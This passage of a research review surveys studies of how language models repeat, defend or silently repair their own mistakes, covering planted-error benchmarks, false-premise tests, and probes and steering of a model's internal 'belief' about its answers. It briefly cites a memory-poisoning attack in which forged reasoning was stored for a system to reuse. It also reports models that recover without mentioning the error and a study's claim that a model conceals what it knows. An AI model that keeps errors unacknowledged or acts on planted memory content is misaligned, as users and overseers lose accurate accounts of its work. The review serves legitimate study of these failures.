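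Chakrabarti also measured semantic entropy, a common warning sign of hallucination that is higher when answers sampled from the same model differ more in meaning. In Qwen3-8B, it averaged 0.255 on the first unsupported claim in a run and 0.167 on the ones that followed, and the smaller models showed a similar drop. The models therefore appear more confident in later errors than in the first, so a detector that relies on signs of uncertainty will tend to miss the later ones.

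*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, distinguishes errors that merely follow earlier errors from errors that depend on them. In one trace it discusses, a model gives the remainder of 1024 divided by 33 as 29, when it is 1, and then uses 29 in its later multiplications, so the dependence is visible. Yu and colleagues found direct experimental evidence of reuse in only one setting, an attack in which researchers stored forged reasoning in a system's memory and the system later relied on it. The attack shows that reuse is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary work. To measure its frequency, they propose giving models true, unsupported and refuted premises, varying whether an independent check takes place, and counting how often the model uses each premise.

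### Conversations about images

A picture stays in the input throughout a conversation about it, so a model that repeats an earlier mistake about the picture does so even though the evidence is still available. Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*. In a preliminary study, they asked GPT-4V (GPT-4 with image input) and two open models to describe pictures in detail. When a description contained a mistake, they asked a question about the mistaken detail, once in the same conversation and once separately with only the picture. They then considered only the questions a model could answer correctly from the picture alone. In the conversation, more than 59% of its answers to those questions agreed with its earlier mistake.

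That experiment applied the fresh-session test to the models' own errors. The main experiment, MMHalSnowball, used planted errors instead, so that all the models would face the same ones. ChatGPT wrote 4,973 false descriptions, and Zhong and colleagues placed each in the conversation as though the model being tested had written it. The accuracy of the open models fell by between 31 and 73 percentage points. LLaVA-1.5 dropped from 71% to 15%, and it gave the planted wrong answer to 78% of the questions it had answered correctly without the description. A correct description raised its accuracy to 89%, and an unrelated question and answer lowered it only to 65%, so most of the drop came from the false content rather than the extra text. GPT-4V lost only 8 points, from 60% to 52%, and sometimes pointed out the error in the earlier description.

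For each token, Zhong and colleagues' remedy combines the model's prediction from the whole conversation with its prediction from the picture and the current question alone. With this remedy, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy after a false description rose from 15% to 33%, still less than half its accuracy with no description.

In *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the main mistake comes from the user. The benchmark contains 4,992 six-turn conversations. In the first two turns, the user asks about details of a picture. At turn 3, the user asks a question that assumes something false, such as why an object that isn't in the picture is running. At turn 4, the user refers back to the false detail with a word like "it". At turn 5, the user asks the model to draw a conclusion from it, and at turn 6, the user tells the model to look closely at the image again. Jiang and colleagues tested 11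 models on 2,000 of these conversations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each turn for five of the models.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.4 | 31.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.0 | 33.3 | 57.0 | 26.7 | 9.4 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 35.0 | 51.0 | 24.3 | 10.6 | 74.4 |
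| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 39.0 | 46.7 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 77.8 |
| Seed-1.6 | 65.6 | 37.8 | 69.3 | 64.0 | 62.6 | 78.3 |

LLaVA-1.5 almost always accepted the false premise at once. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected it more than half the time at turn 3, but by turn 5 they were right in only about one conversation in ten. GPT-5 and Seed-1.6 held up much better, although GPT-5 got turns 3 to 5 all right in only 23% of conversations and Seed-1.6 in 42%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the decline to the influence of the accumulating text. However, the kind of question also changes between turns. Every model did worse at turn 2, before the explicit false premise, when the questions moved on to finer details, so some of the later changes may also reflect difficulty. A matching set of conversations with the same questions and no false premise would have separated the two effects. GPT-5 graded all the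 answers, including its own, and its grades correlated with those of three human experts at above 0.85.

A model that goes along with a user's false premise is also failing in a different way from one that defends its own mistake. It may be deferring to the user or treating the premise as part of the task. Zhong and colleagues' remedy more than doubled LLaVA-1.5's accuracy after a planted description, but here the model was right 0.5% of the time at turn 5 with or without the remedy.

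Nearly every model recovered sharply at turn 6, and Qwen3-VL-32B went from 9% to 69%. Jiang and colleagues infer that the earlier text had suppressed information from the picture without erasing it. They also point out that turn 6 doesn't test unprompted self-correction, since the user has just told the model to look again.

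## Experiments that plant a mistake in the model's answer

Different models make different mistakes, so a test on their own errors gives each one a different task. If a model fails to correct its error, it is also unclear whether it could have given the right answer. Experimenters can avoid both problems by writing the mistake themselves. They can give every model the same mistake and make it so simple that the model could almost certainly have answered correctly. But the model didn't make this mistake, so it may react differently than it would to its own.

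### The same error in two places

A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. An experimenter can therefore write the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. Tsui used this to build Self-Correction Bench. In one version of a question, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model's reply already begins "The answer is 3." In the other version, the user's message includes that sentence after the question. In Tsui's example, the model stops right after the "3" in the first version but explains that the answer is 2 in the second.

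He tested 14 open models without reasoning traces on three sets of errors:

- SCLI5, short for "Self-Correct Like I am 5", has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. The planted answer is off by one or the wrong way round.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school mathematics problems with worked solutions, into which GPT-4.1 wrote one mistake each. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked that the mistake led to a wrong answer.
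- PRM800K-SC has 448 harder mathematics problems with faulty solutions that a language model had really produced, though not the model under test.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged whether the models reached the right answer. On a sample of 238 responses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both agreed with Gemini 95% of the time. The table shows the average accuracy of the 14 models. Its last column is for a test in which Tsui added the word "Wait" after the planted error.

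| Dataset | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

These averages give a blind spot of 79% on GSM8K-SC (1 − 18.3/88.1), 45% on SCLI5 and 68% on PRM800K-SC. Tsui reports an overall average of 64.5%.

The models differed widely. On the trivial questions, Llama-4-Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn and Mistral-Small from 4.2%. The problem also appeared in a closed model, Claude Sonnet 4, which corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in user messages but only 42.7% in its own turn, and had an average blind spot of 41.4%. It appeared outside mathematics too. On logic puzzles and questions about objects changing hands, four open models had an average blind spot of 62.8%. Tsui couldn't test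 most closed models because their providers don't let users write the start of a reply.

Because the benchmark scores only the final answer, a model could have no blind spot at all without ever admitting a mistake.

The two versions also differ in what normally comes next. A user's message calls for a reply, but a model can naturally stop after a reply that already contains an answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted sentences such as "It is definitively the case that the answer is X" into partial solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and in 97.7% of cases the model wrote nothing more. The same model has one of the larger blind spots in Tsui's study, about 90% on average. Some of the gap may therefore come from models treating the answer as finished rather than from reluctance to contradict themselves. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effect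 of a turn's label from that of its position in the conversation, and he limits his claims to the effect of "conversational role".

### "Wait", new training examples and steering

Adding "Wait" cut the average blind spot by 89.3% and raised accuracy on all three datasets. On SCLI5, the models did better with "Wait" than when the error was in the user's message. "But" and "However" also helped, though less, with about 61% and 60% accuracy on GSM8K-SC compared with 80% for "Wait". The models must already have been able to correct most of these errors.

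But "Wait" keeps the model from stopping and also hints that something is wrong. Every planted answer in the benchmark was wrong, so reconsidering could hardly do any harm. The test doesn't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer, which retraction precision would capture.

Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some had negative ones. They often write the marker themselves. QwQ-32B, for instance, began its continuation with "Wait," after 72.5% of the errors in GSM8K-SC. Qwen3-14B can run with or without a reasoning trace, which allows a comparison within one model. With errors in its own turn, its average accuracy over the three datasets was 11.7% with reasoning off, 86.8% with reasoning off and "Wait" added, and 84.3% with reasoning on.

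Tsui's explanation is that ordinary chat training data contains few correction markers. He counted how often seven of them, including "Wait", "But" and "Hmm", appeared in the responses of five widely used fine-tuning datasets. The median response in each dataset contained none, and the response at the 95th percentile contained one. In two datasets of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170.

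To test the explanation, he fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 of these reasoning traces. The table compares the model before and after.

| Dataset | User's message: before | After | Model's turn: before | After | Blind spot: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 79.7% | 67.8% | 13.6% | 61.9% | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| GSM8K-SC | 65.2% | 55.6% | 1.9% | 36.3% | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| PRM800K-SC | 18.1% | 29.5% | 2.0% | 23.2% | 0.89 | 0.21 |

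On SCLI5, the blind spot after training is 1 − 0.619/0.678, or about 0.09. Across the three datasets, the average blind spot fell by 76.0%.

On SCLI5 and GSM8K-SC, the blind spot shrank after fine-tuning partly because the model became worse at correcting errors in the user's message, by 12 and 10 percentage points. If that accuracy had stayed the same, the blind spot would have been 0.22 instead of 0.09 on SCLI5 and 0.44 instead of 0.35 on GSM8K-SC, so the drop accounts for roughly a sixth of the apparent improvement on those two sets. The rest comes from better accuracy on errors in the model's own turn, which rose by 48 and 34 points. On PRM800K-SC, both accuracies rose, and the fine-tuned model did better on errors in its own turn than the model before fine-tuning had done on errors in the user's message.

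More than 98% of the traces came from outside mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematics problems. This suggests that it learned a general habit of reconsidering rather than new facts. The feature of the traces that taught this habit is less clear, because they also contain longer reasoning and one-by-one elimination of wrong options.

Tsui's last test left the text alone and changed the model's internal activations. At the final token of the planted error, he recorded the residual stream in both versions of each problem. The average difference between the two gave him a direction:

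d = mean of (h with the error in the model's turn − h with the error in the user's message).

He then subtracted a multiple of d while the model was processing an error in its own turn, which made the error look more like the user's. He derived d from GSM8K-SC and applied it to all three datasets. On GSM8K-SC, subtracting three times d raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size left accuracy at 1.9%, and a change in the opposite direction reduced it to zero. On the trivial questions, subtracting three times d raised accuracy from 13.6% to 48.6%.

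Steering recovered only part of Llama's ability to correct errors, since the model corrected 65.2% of the GSM8K-SC errors when they were in the user's message. When steering was too strong, at five times d, accuracy on the trivial questions dropped back to 27.3%, and the model sometimes wrote the marker for a new turn before correcting itself, as if it were answering someone else. For Qwen2.5-7B on SCLI5, the effect was no larger than chance would explain, though that model had little blind spot there to begin with.

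"Wait" helps both models a great deal but barely moves the activations along this direction. Tsui concludes that at least two nearly independent mechanisms can trigger a correction. One depends on whose turn contains the error, and the other probably comes from what usually follows a word like "Wait" in ordinary text.

### Planted errors and real ones

The main objection to these experiments is that nobody knows how well planted errors represent real ones. A model would almost never write "The answer is 3" after "What is 1 + 1?" because it would have to choose very improbable tokens, whereas a real mistake was probable enough for it to generate.

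Tsui replies that his question requires planted errors. To show that a model fails to use knowledge it has, he needs errors that the model can correct in at least one condition. If a model fails to correct a real error, it may not know the answer. The formula also doesn't work on real errors, because experimenters collect uncorrected mistakes by picking cases where the model ended up wrong. The model's accuracy in its own turn is then zero by definition, and the blind spot is always 100%.

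He therefore asked a simpler question about real errors. He took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, showed each model its own faulty solutions as part of a user's message, and counted how often it now reached the right answer. The results ranged from 4.3% to 10.8%:

| Model | Source of errors | Number of errors | Corrected when shown as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 198 | 6.1% |
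| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 172 | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 274 | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Facts (RewardBench 2) | 76 | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts (RewardBench 2) | 130 | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 138 | 4.3% |

These are far below the rates for planted errors. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65% of the errors that GPT-4.1 had written into school mathematics solutions, but at most 11% of its own. Part of the difference comes from harder problems. When Tsui left out the two sources of competition mathematics in ProcessBench, the ProcessBench rates rose to between 10.5% and 12.5%. Still, the models missed about nine in ten of these real mistakes even after the speaker label changed, so the label can't be the main reason.

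Tsui calls the 4.3–10.8% a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Only recoveries count, so a model that spotted the mistake but then gave another wrong answer would score nothing. But some of the successes may be luck, since a model that attempts a problem again will sometimes get it right without noticing the mistake. Ruling this out would require a comparison with fresh attempts. The samples are also small. For Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions, the 95% interval runs from almost zero to about 10%.

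Tsui's result is compatible with the fresh-session test in which GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims, because Zhang and colleagues asked directly about the one false claim, while Tsui gave the model a whole solution and left it to find the mistake. Tsui's test is closer to what happens when a user pastes in an answer without suspecting a mistake.

### Recovery in the middle of a solution

If models fail to correct planted errors partly because the answer looks finished, they should do better when there is still work to do. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors early in a solution and let the models carry on. They did the following:

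1. The model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution.
2. Llama 3.1 405B changed something in that opening, such as a decimal point, an operator or a key phrase.
3. The model continued from the altered text, which appeared to be its own unfinished answer.
4. Llama 3.1 405B, with the correct solution at hand, judged the final answer.

In a second condition, all seven models tested received the same opening, which came from another model. Both conditions used planted errors. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in GSM8K and in MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

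| Model | GSM8K, no error | Own opening, altered | Other model's opening, altered | MATH-500, no error | Own opening, altered | Other model's opening, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 | 20.6 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 45.4 | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 | 57.8 | 25.4 | 28.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 | 85.5 | 61.6 | 50.8 |
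| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 75.0 | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Only R1 was nearly unaffected by the errors. The other six models lost an average of 61.6 percentage points on GSM8K when the openings of their own answers contained a mistake. Silver and colleagues nevertheless stress that models without special training in reasoning sometimes recovered, and sometimes acknowledged the mistake. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her usual rate for overtime, and the planted error changed this to 1.5. Llama 3.3 calculated a rate of $15, then wrote that the problem gives 1.2, not 1.5, and corrected the rate to $12. In other cases, models recovered without mentioning the mistake. The study describes both kinds of recovery but doesn't count them, so it doesn't show how often a reader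 would have learned of the mistake.

The ability to recover can be fragile. QwQ recovered on 66.4% of GSM8K problems when continuing its own altered openings, but on only 24.0% when continuing another model's. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ often failed to start questioning itself when the style of the opening differed from its usual reasoning. R1 did not have this problem.

The overtime error was easy to catch in one respect, because the correct figure was still in the question. When GPT-4 gave a false factor of 9677, by contrast, only a calculation could reveal the error. Silver and colleagues note that their errors may be artificially easy to correct for reasons like the one in the overtime example, and they suggest planting wrong steps that the model itself is likely to generate.

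The two studies also plant errors differently in GSM8K problems. Tsui's GSM8K-SC contains complete wrong solutions, while Silver and colleagues' version stops partway. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 27.5% of the time in Tsui's test and 43.1% in theirs, as one would expect if finished answers discourage correction. But Qwen 2.5 72B recovered more often in Tsui's test, 58.0% of the time compared with 41.8%. Which model seems better at correcting itself therefore depends on the test, and finished answers can't explain the whole blind spot.

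### Following, ignoring or correcting the error

A correct final answer doesn't show how the model reached it. Jia and Mu classified what models did after a planted error, using a method similar to that of Silver and colleagues. They used only problems that the model had already solved correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the solution, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue.

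Suppose the correct step reads "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8", and the altered one says she buys 7 and has 12. Jia and Mu distinguish three outcomes:

- In error propagation, the model goes on with 12 and gets the wrong answer.
- In silent bypass, it continues with 8 as though the altered step weren't there.
- In self-correction, it writes something like "Wait, the problem says she buys 3, not 7" and recovers.

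Error propagation is a form of doubling down, and silent bypass is a silent repair. The scheme has no category for a model that retracts the altered step but then gets the answer wrong for another reason, so such a case counts as propagation.

In their main experiment, Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small Google model, produced 21,238 continuations on GSM8K, the general-knowledge test MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Claude Haiku classified the unclear cases.

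| Dataset | Accuracy without an error | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| All continuations | | 45.3% | 26.9% | 27.8% |

The 27% figure for self-correction is too high if self-correction means openly acknowledging the error. Jia and Mu instructed Haiku to count some continuations as self-correction even when the model used the right value without comment. They also had Haiku use four different instructions to rejudge the 15,336 continuations that did not propagate the error. The share it classed as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

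Two human annotators then labelled 500 continuations and agreed on 97.4% of them. They moved 86 of the 119 continuations originally labelled as self-correction to silent bypass. The strictest definition of correction matched their judgement best, on 84% of the cases, compared with 63% for the original instructions. Under that definition, at most 10.8% of the continuations that didn't propagate the error contain a correction, which is about 8% of all continuations. So when Gemma recovered from a planted error, it usually didn't mention the error.

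The figures for error propagation are more reliable, because they depend on whether the final answer was wrong. The annotators agreed with each other on every case, and with the original labels on 96.2%. The exception is BIG-Bench Hard, where the annotators checked a sample of 35 continuations that the scoring rule had marked as propagation and found that 40% had reached the right answer in a form the rule did not recognise. The 40.9% in the table is therefore probably too high, but propagation was still more common on BIG-Bench Hard than on MMLU in a random sample that the annotators checked.

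Jia and Mu's main finding is that models follow planted errors more often when the task is hard for them. The clearest evidence comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, where the format and the types of error stay the same. Gemma followed the error in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology, where it scored 93%, and in 52.2% of cases in college mathematics, where it scored 36%. One explanation is that the model can answer an easy question without relying on its written steps, so a wrong step has little effect. On a hard question it needs the steps, so the error carries into the answer.

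They also report that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains, and the type of error for only 0.8%. This overstates the effect of difficulty. The hardest category in the analysis is multi-step arithmetic with altered numbers, where Gemma followed the error 64.5% of the time. On the same kind of arithmetic, it followed false arguments only 18.6% of the time. The hardest category includes no false arguments, so they attribute an effect to difficulty that depends heavily on the type of error.

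Gemma also followed early errors more often than late ones, at 33.5% for early errors, 27.4% for those in the middle and 22.5% for late ones. If a model were equally likely to recover at every step, it should follow early errors less often, because it has more steps left in which to recover. The opposite pattern fits the idea that a mistake becomes harder to undo as the model builds on it. However, a late error also comes after more correct work that the model can still use, and the harder problems tended to have shorter solutions, so length and difficulty vary with position. Jia and Mu couldn't completely separate these influences.

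Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which did worse on the original questions, followed the planted error in 57.2% of cases overall. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, did so in only 5.1% of cases on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu attribute these low rates to its training, which encourages it to check its work. But they altered the steps in the answer that follows its reasoning trace. If the trace remained in the input, the model could go back to the solution it had already worked out, so the comparison with the other two models may overstate how well it resists planted errors.

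### False statements in the prompt

Models don't always correct an error even when it appears outside their own turn. *PHRBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of 4,820 items, presents the false statement as background information before the question. It pairs each of 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming with one true statement and either three or ten false ones. For example, a question about which of four alcohols has the highest boiling point comes with the claim that branching raises the boiling point by strengthening the forces between molecules. In fact, branching generally weakens them.

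The researchers ran 18 models ten times on each item and sorted the responses by how the model handled the false statement. On average across models, 40% of responses accepted it, 45% worked around it without settling whether it was true, and 15% identified and corrected it. In Tsui's tests, models reached the right answer in 62% to 91% of cases when the error was in the user's message. The two measures differ, since a PHRBENCH response can be right without correcting anything. The situations differ too. Tsui's user proposes an answer, so a model has to contradict the user to answer correctly. In PHRBENCH, the false statement is background, which a model can leave unchallenged while it works on the question.

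Within a family of models, larger versions corrected the false statement more often, but it also reduced their accuracy more. The table compares their accuracy with the true and the false statements.

| Model | With a true statement | With a false statement | Points lost | Loss relative to the first figure | Responses that corrected the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 4.0 | 16% | 7.6% |
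| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.5% | 38.0% | 6.5 | 15% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.2% | 44.2% | 8.0 | 15% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.0% | 43.8% | 2.2 | 5% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.2% | 47.4% | 10.8 | 19% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.2% | 31.9% | 2.3 | 7% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.4% | 40.9% | 7.5 | 15% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6% | 44.7% | 16.9 | 27% | 3.7% |

*PHRBENCH* describes this as a "strong-model trap", in which better reasoning comes with greater vulnerability. In the Qwen2.5 family, the largest model lost twice as many points as the smallest, but mostly because it had about twice as many right answers to lose. The relative loss stayed at about 15%. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 families, the relative loss did grow with size. Some of that growth may come from the comparison condition, which gives the model a true and relevant statement that a stronger model may be better able to use.

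Models that corrected the false statement didn't always reach the right answer. Qwen3-235B corrected it in 39.1% of responses, the highest rate of any model, but both corrected it and reached the right answer in 24.9%. Eleven of the 18 models did both in fewer than 10% of responses.

GPT-5.2 doesn't fit the trend for size. It was the most accurate model when given true statements, but it corrected false ones less often than every other model except GLM-4-9B, which is much smaller. One reason may be that its responses to false statements were short, which left little room to dispute a premise. They averaged 45 tokens, compared with 415 for Qwen3-235B. GPT-5.2 might have rejected some false statements without saying so, but it can't have rejected them all, because it lost more accuracy than any other model.

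## Evidence from inside the model

When a model stands by a wrong answer, its text doesn't show whether the model detected the mistake internally. Its activations might represent the answer as false even while the model keeps defending it, or they might represent it the same way as a true answer.

Researchers look for such a mark with a probe, usually a simple linear classifier. They record the model's activations at one point in the text for many answers, label each answer as right or wrong, and fit weights that separate the two groups. They often score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

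### Belief and retraction

Yang and Jia's retraction test has a model continue writing after a wrong answer that it can refute elsewhere. They ran it on two sets of questions. The Wikidata questions ask for a person with a given profession and birthplace. The Celebrity questions ask for the child of a little-known parent, which models are worse at than naming a celebrity's parents. Llama 3.3 70B judged whether the model took the answer back, and it agreed with human judgement on 77 of 80 examples.

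| Model | Wikidata: recall | Wikidata: precision | Celebrity: recall | Celebrity: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 90.1% | 14.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 88.2% | 2.9% | 96.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13.2% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 88.2% |

The models rarely retracted an answer, but the answers they did retract were usually wrong. The precision figures for Qwen and OLMo on Celebrity deserve little weight because they come from only 30 and 17 retractions, respectively, in sets of about 1,000 wrong answers and far fewer right ones.

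Recall also depended on the wording of the question. On Wikidata, Llama's recall rose from 26% to 46% when the question began "Can you name", and fell to 6% when it ended "Just name one". A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, retracted 53% of its wrong answers with 91% precision.

To find out why recall was low, Yang and Jia trained probes on 2,400 short answers to unrelated trivia and science questions. Half the answers were right, and GPT-4-turbo had written the wrong ones. Yang and Jia call the probe's score the model's "belief" in its answer. On the Wikidata and Celebrity answers, belief was a poor predictor of whether an answer was right but a much better predictor of whether the model would retract it. The models took back answers with low belief scores and kept those with high ones, including many that they could refute when asked.

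The model's uncertainty predicted retraction barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.518 for the spread of its token probabilities and 0.533 for disagreement among five sampled answers.

### Changing the belief

A correlation between belief and retraction doesn't establish that one affects the other, so Yang and Jia also changed the belief directly. From the same trivia and science answers, they computed a direction for each layer:

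v = mean activation after right answers − mean activation after wrong answers.

They then added or subtracted a multiple of v at the last token of the model's answer and did not intervene on any later token. Subtracting v, which steers the model towards disbelief, made all three models retract more than 70% of their answers. Adding v brought retraction close to zero.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on Wikidata. The last column gives the share of right answers that the model took back, which follows from recall and precision because the test had 601 wrong and 601 right answers.

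| Condition | Recall | Precision | Right answers taken back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 25.8% | 90.1% | 3% |
| Steered towards disbelief | 92.7% | 51.6% | 87% |
| Steered towards belief | 0.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned | 84.5% | 78.2% | 24% |
| Fine-tuned, then steered towards disbelief | 100% | 50.1% | almost 100% |
| Fine-tuned, then steered towards belief | 28.5% | 91.4% | 3% |
| Steered only according to a second probe | 74.2% | 80.5% | 18% |

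Steering towards disbelief made the model reject right answers almost as readily as wrong ones. The direction therefore controls whether the model retracts an answer, but steering along it does not help the model identify wrong answers.

The effect also appeared in mathematics, though less clearly. Yang and Jia took 188 GSM8K problems that Llama had got wrong, had GPT-4.1 mark the first wrong token, and steered at that token and the nine before it. Steering towards disbelief led to the right answer in 37.8% of cases, but steering towards belief, which should have entrenched the mistake, also led to the right answer in 17.6%. About half the gain may therefore come from disturbing the calculation at the right place, regardless of steering direction.

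### Stopping and attention

A model's belief in its answer affects retraction partly by influencing whether it keeps writing. Without steering, Llama stopped right after 74% of its Wikidata answers. Steering towards disbelief cut this to 0.2%, and the model went on to give details such as the person's birthplace, which could expose the mistake. Steering towards belief raised the share to 98.7%.

Yang and Jia added "is" after the name to prevent the early stop, so the model had to continue from "Hillary Clinton is". Without steering, Llama's recall on Wikidata rose from 26% to 57%, while precision fell from 90% to 83%. The extra word made no difference on Celebrity.

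Stopping can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen stopped right after only 0.3% of its Wikidata answers and OLMo after 5.6%, yet both retracted less often than Llama. Steering also worked when the model had to continue. With "is" in place, steering Llama towards disbelief raised its recall on Wikidata from 57% to 97%.

To trace this remaining effect, they copied attention weights and value vectors separately from a steered run into an unsteered one. Attention weights set how much a token takes from each earlier position, and value vectors carry what it takes. With the added "is", copying the weights raised recall on Wikidata only from 57% to 59%, while copying the value vectors raised it to 98%. Disbelief seems to work mainly by changing what later tokens read from the answer. The comparison isn't quite even, since they copied the weights of 48 selected attention heads but the value vectors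 at every layer. Without the added "is", the value vectors restored less than half the effect of steering.

### What fine-tuning changed

Yang and Jia then trained the models to retract, using supervised fine-tuning on right answers followed by "is the correct answer" and wrong ones followed by "is not the correct answer". Llama's recall rose to 85% on Wikidata and 90% on Celebrity, and Qwen and OLMo reached 79% and 85% respectively on Wikidata. Llama also took back 24% of its right answers on Wikidata, up from 3%. Each model had learned to give a verdict after every answer and was tested on the kind of question it had trained on, so the result doesn't show that it would retract a wrong answer in an ordinary conversation.

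The original direction v still controlled the fine-tuned models. Steering Llama towards belief undid most of the gain on Wikidata, as the table shows, and steering it towards disbelief made it reject nearly everything. The original probes also separated right from wrong answers better after fine-tuning. Yang and Jia conclude that fine-tuning mainly made the model's beliefs more accurate and left the link from belief to retraction in place. The steering results are good evidence that the link remained. The evidence for more accurate beliefs is that the probe scores and the verdicts improved together, but this could also happen if training taught the model to work out its verdict earlier, where the probe could read it.

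Another of their experiments complicates the idea that the unmodified model held a false belief. They trained a second probe on Llama's own right and wrong answers, and it distinguished them with 82% accuracy. They then steered towards disbelief only where this probe classified the answer as wrong, and towards belief elsewhere, which raised recall to 74%. So the activations contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong that the belief probe had missed.

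### Error signals that models don't act on

Other studies have found such information too. For *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether the answer was correct. Gemma answered yes for 98% of its right answers, but also for 68% of its wrong ones.

Kumaran and colleagues could predict a model's later verdict on its own answer from the activations at the line break just after the answer. Among wrong answers, a probe on these activations reached an AUROC of 0.958, against 0.715 for the best prediction from the model's stated confidence and token probabilities. A transformer's activations at one position depend only on the text up to that point, so the later request to verify can't have produced this signal. When the researchers corrupted the information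 about the answer, restoring the activations at the line break brought error detection back.

This suggests that Gemma had largely formed its judgement before anyone asked for it. But it judged two thirds of its wrong answers to be right. These resemble Yang and Jia's false beliefs, except that here the researchers didn't exclude questions to which Gemma didn't know the answer. Gemma admitted the remaining third were wrong when asked. The experiment always asked, so it doesn't show how many of these errors Gemma would have admitted without being asked.

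In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's written solution to a mathematics problem would end in a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-3B rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones, but the probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.95. For the other four models with results on new problems, the AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. In a smaller sample, the probe reached 0.79 after only the first step of the solution, while a classifier that read the text of that step reached 0.59. The researchers conclude that the model "conceals what it knows".

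Yuan and colleagues tested whether their probe, which predicts failure from the first step, was only detecting hard problems. They generated several solutions to the same problem and compared the probe's scores for the right and wrong ones. Wrong solutions scored higher in Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the probe detected more than difficulty in those models. The difference was small in Qwen2.5-14B. In the one reasoning model, wrong solutions scored slightly lower, but only 14 problems were usable. These results don't show that the models were concealing mistakes, because the probe was trained on the researchers' labels and a model may be unable to report what the probe detects.

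Yuan and colleagues also tried to use the signal to fix mistakes. Steering away from the error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points and sometimes lowered it. When the model retried only the solutions that the answer key marked wrong, accuracy rose by one point. Blending in activations from a correct solution to the same problem cut accuracy from 65% to zero because the output became incoherent. They call the signal "diagnostic, not causal", though the last result mainly shows that transplanting activations between different texts disrupts the model.

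Yuan and colleagues' results don't conflict with Yang and Jia's. Yang and Jia measured whether a model withdrew its answer, which only requires it to change its verdict, whereas Yuan and colleagues counted success only when the model produced a right solution, which it may not have been able to do.

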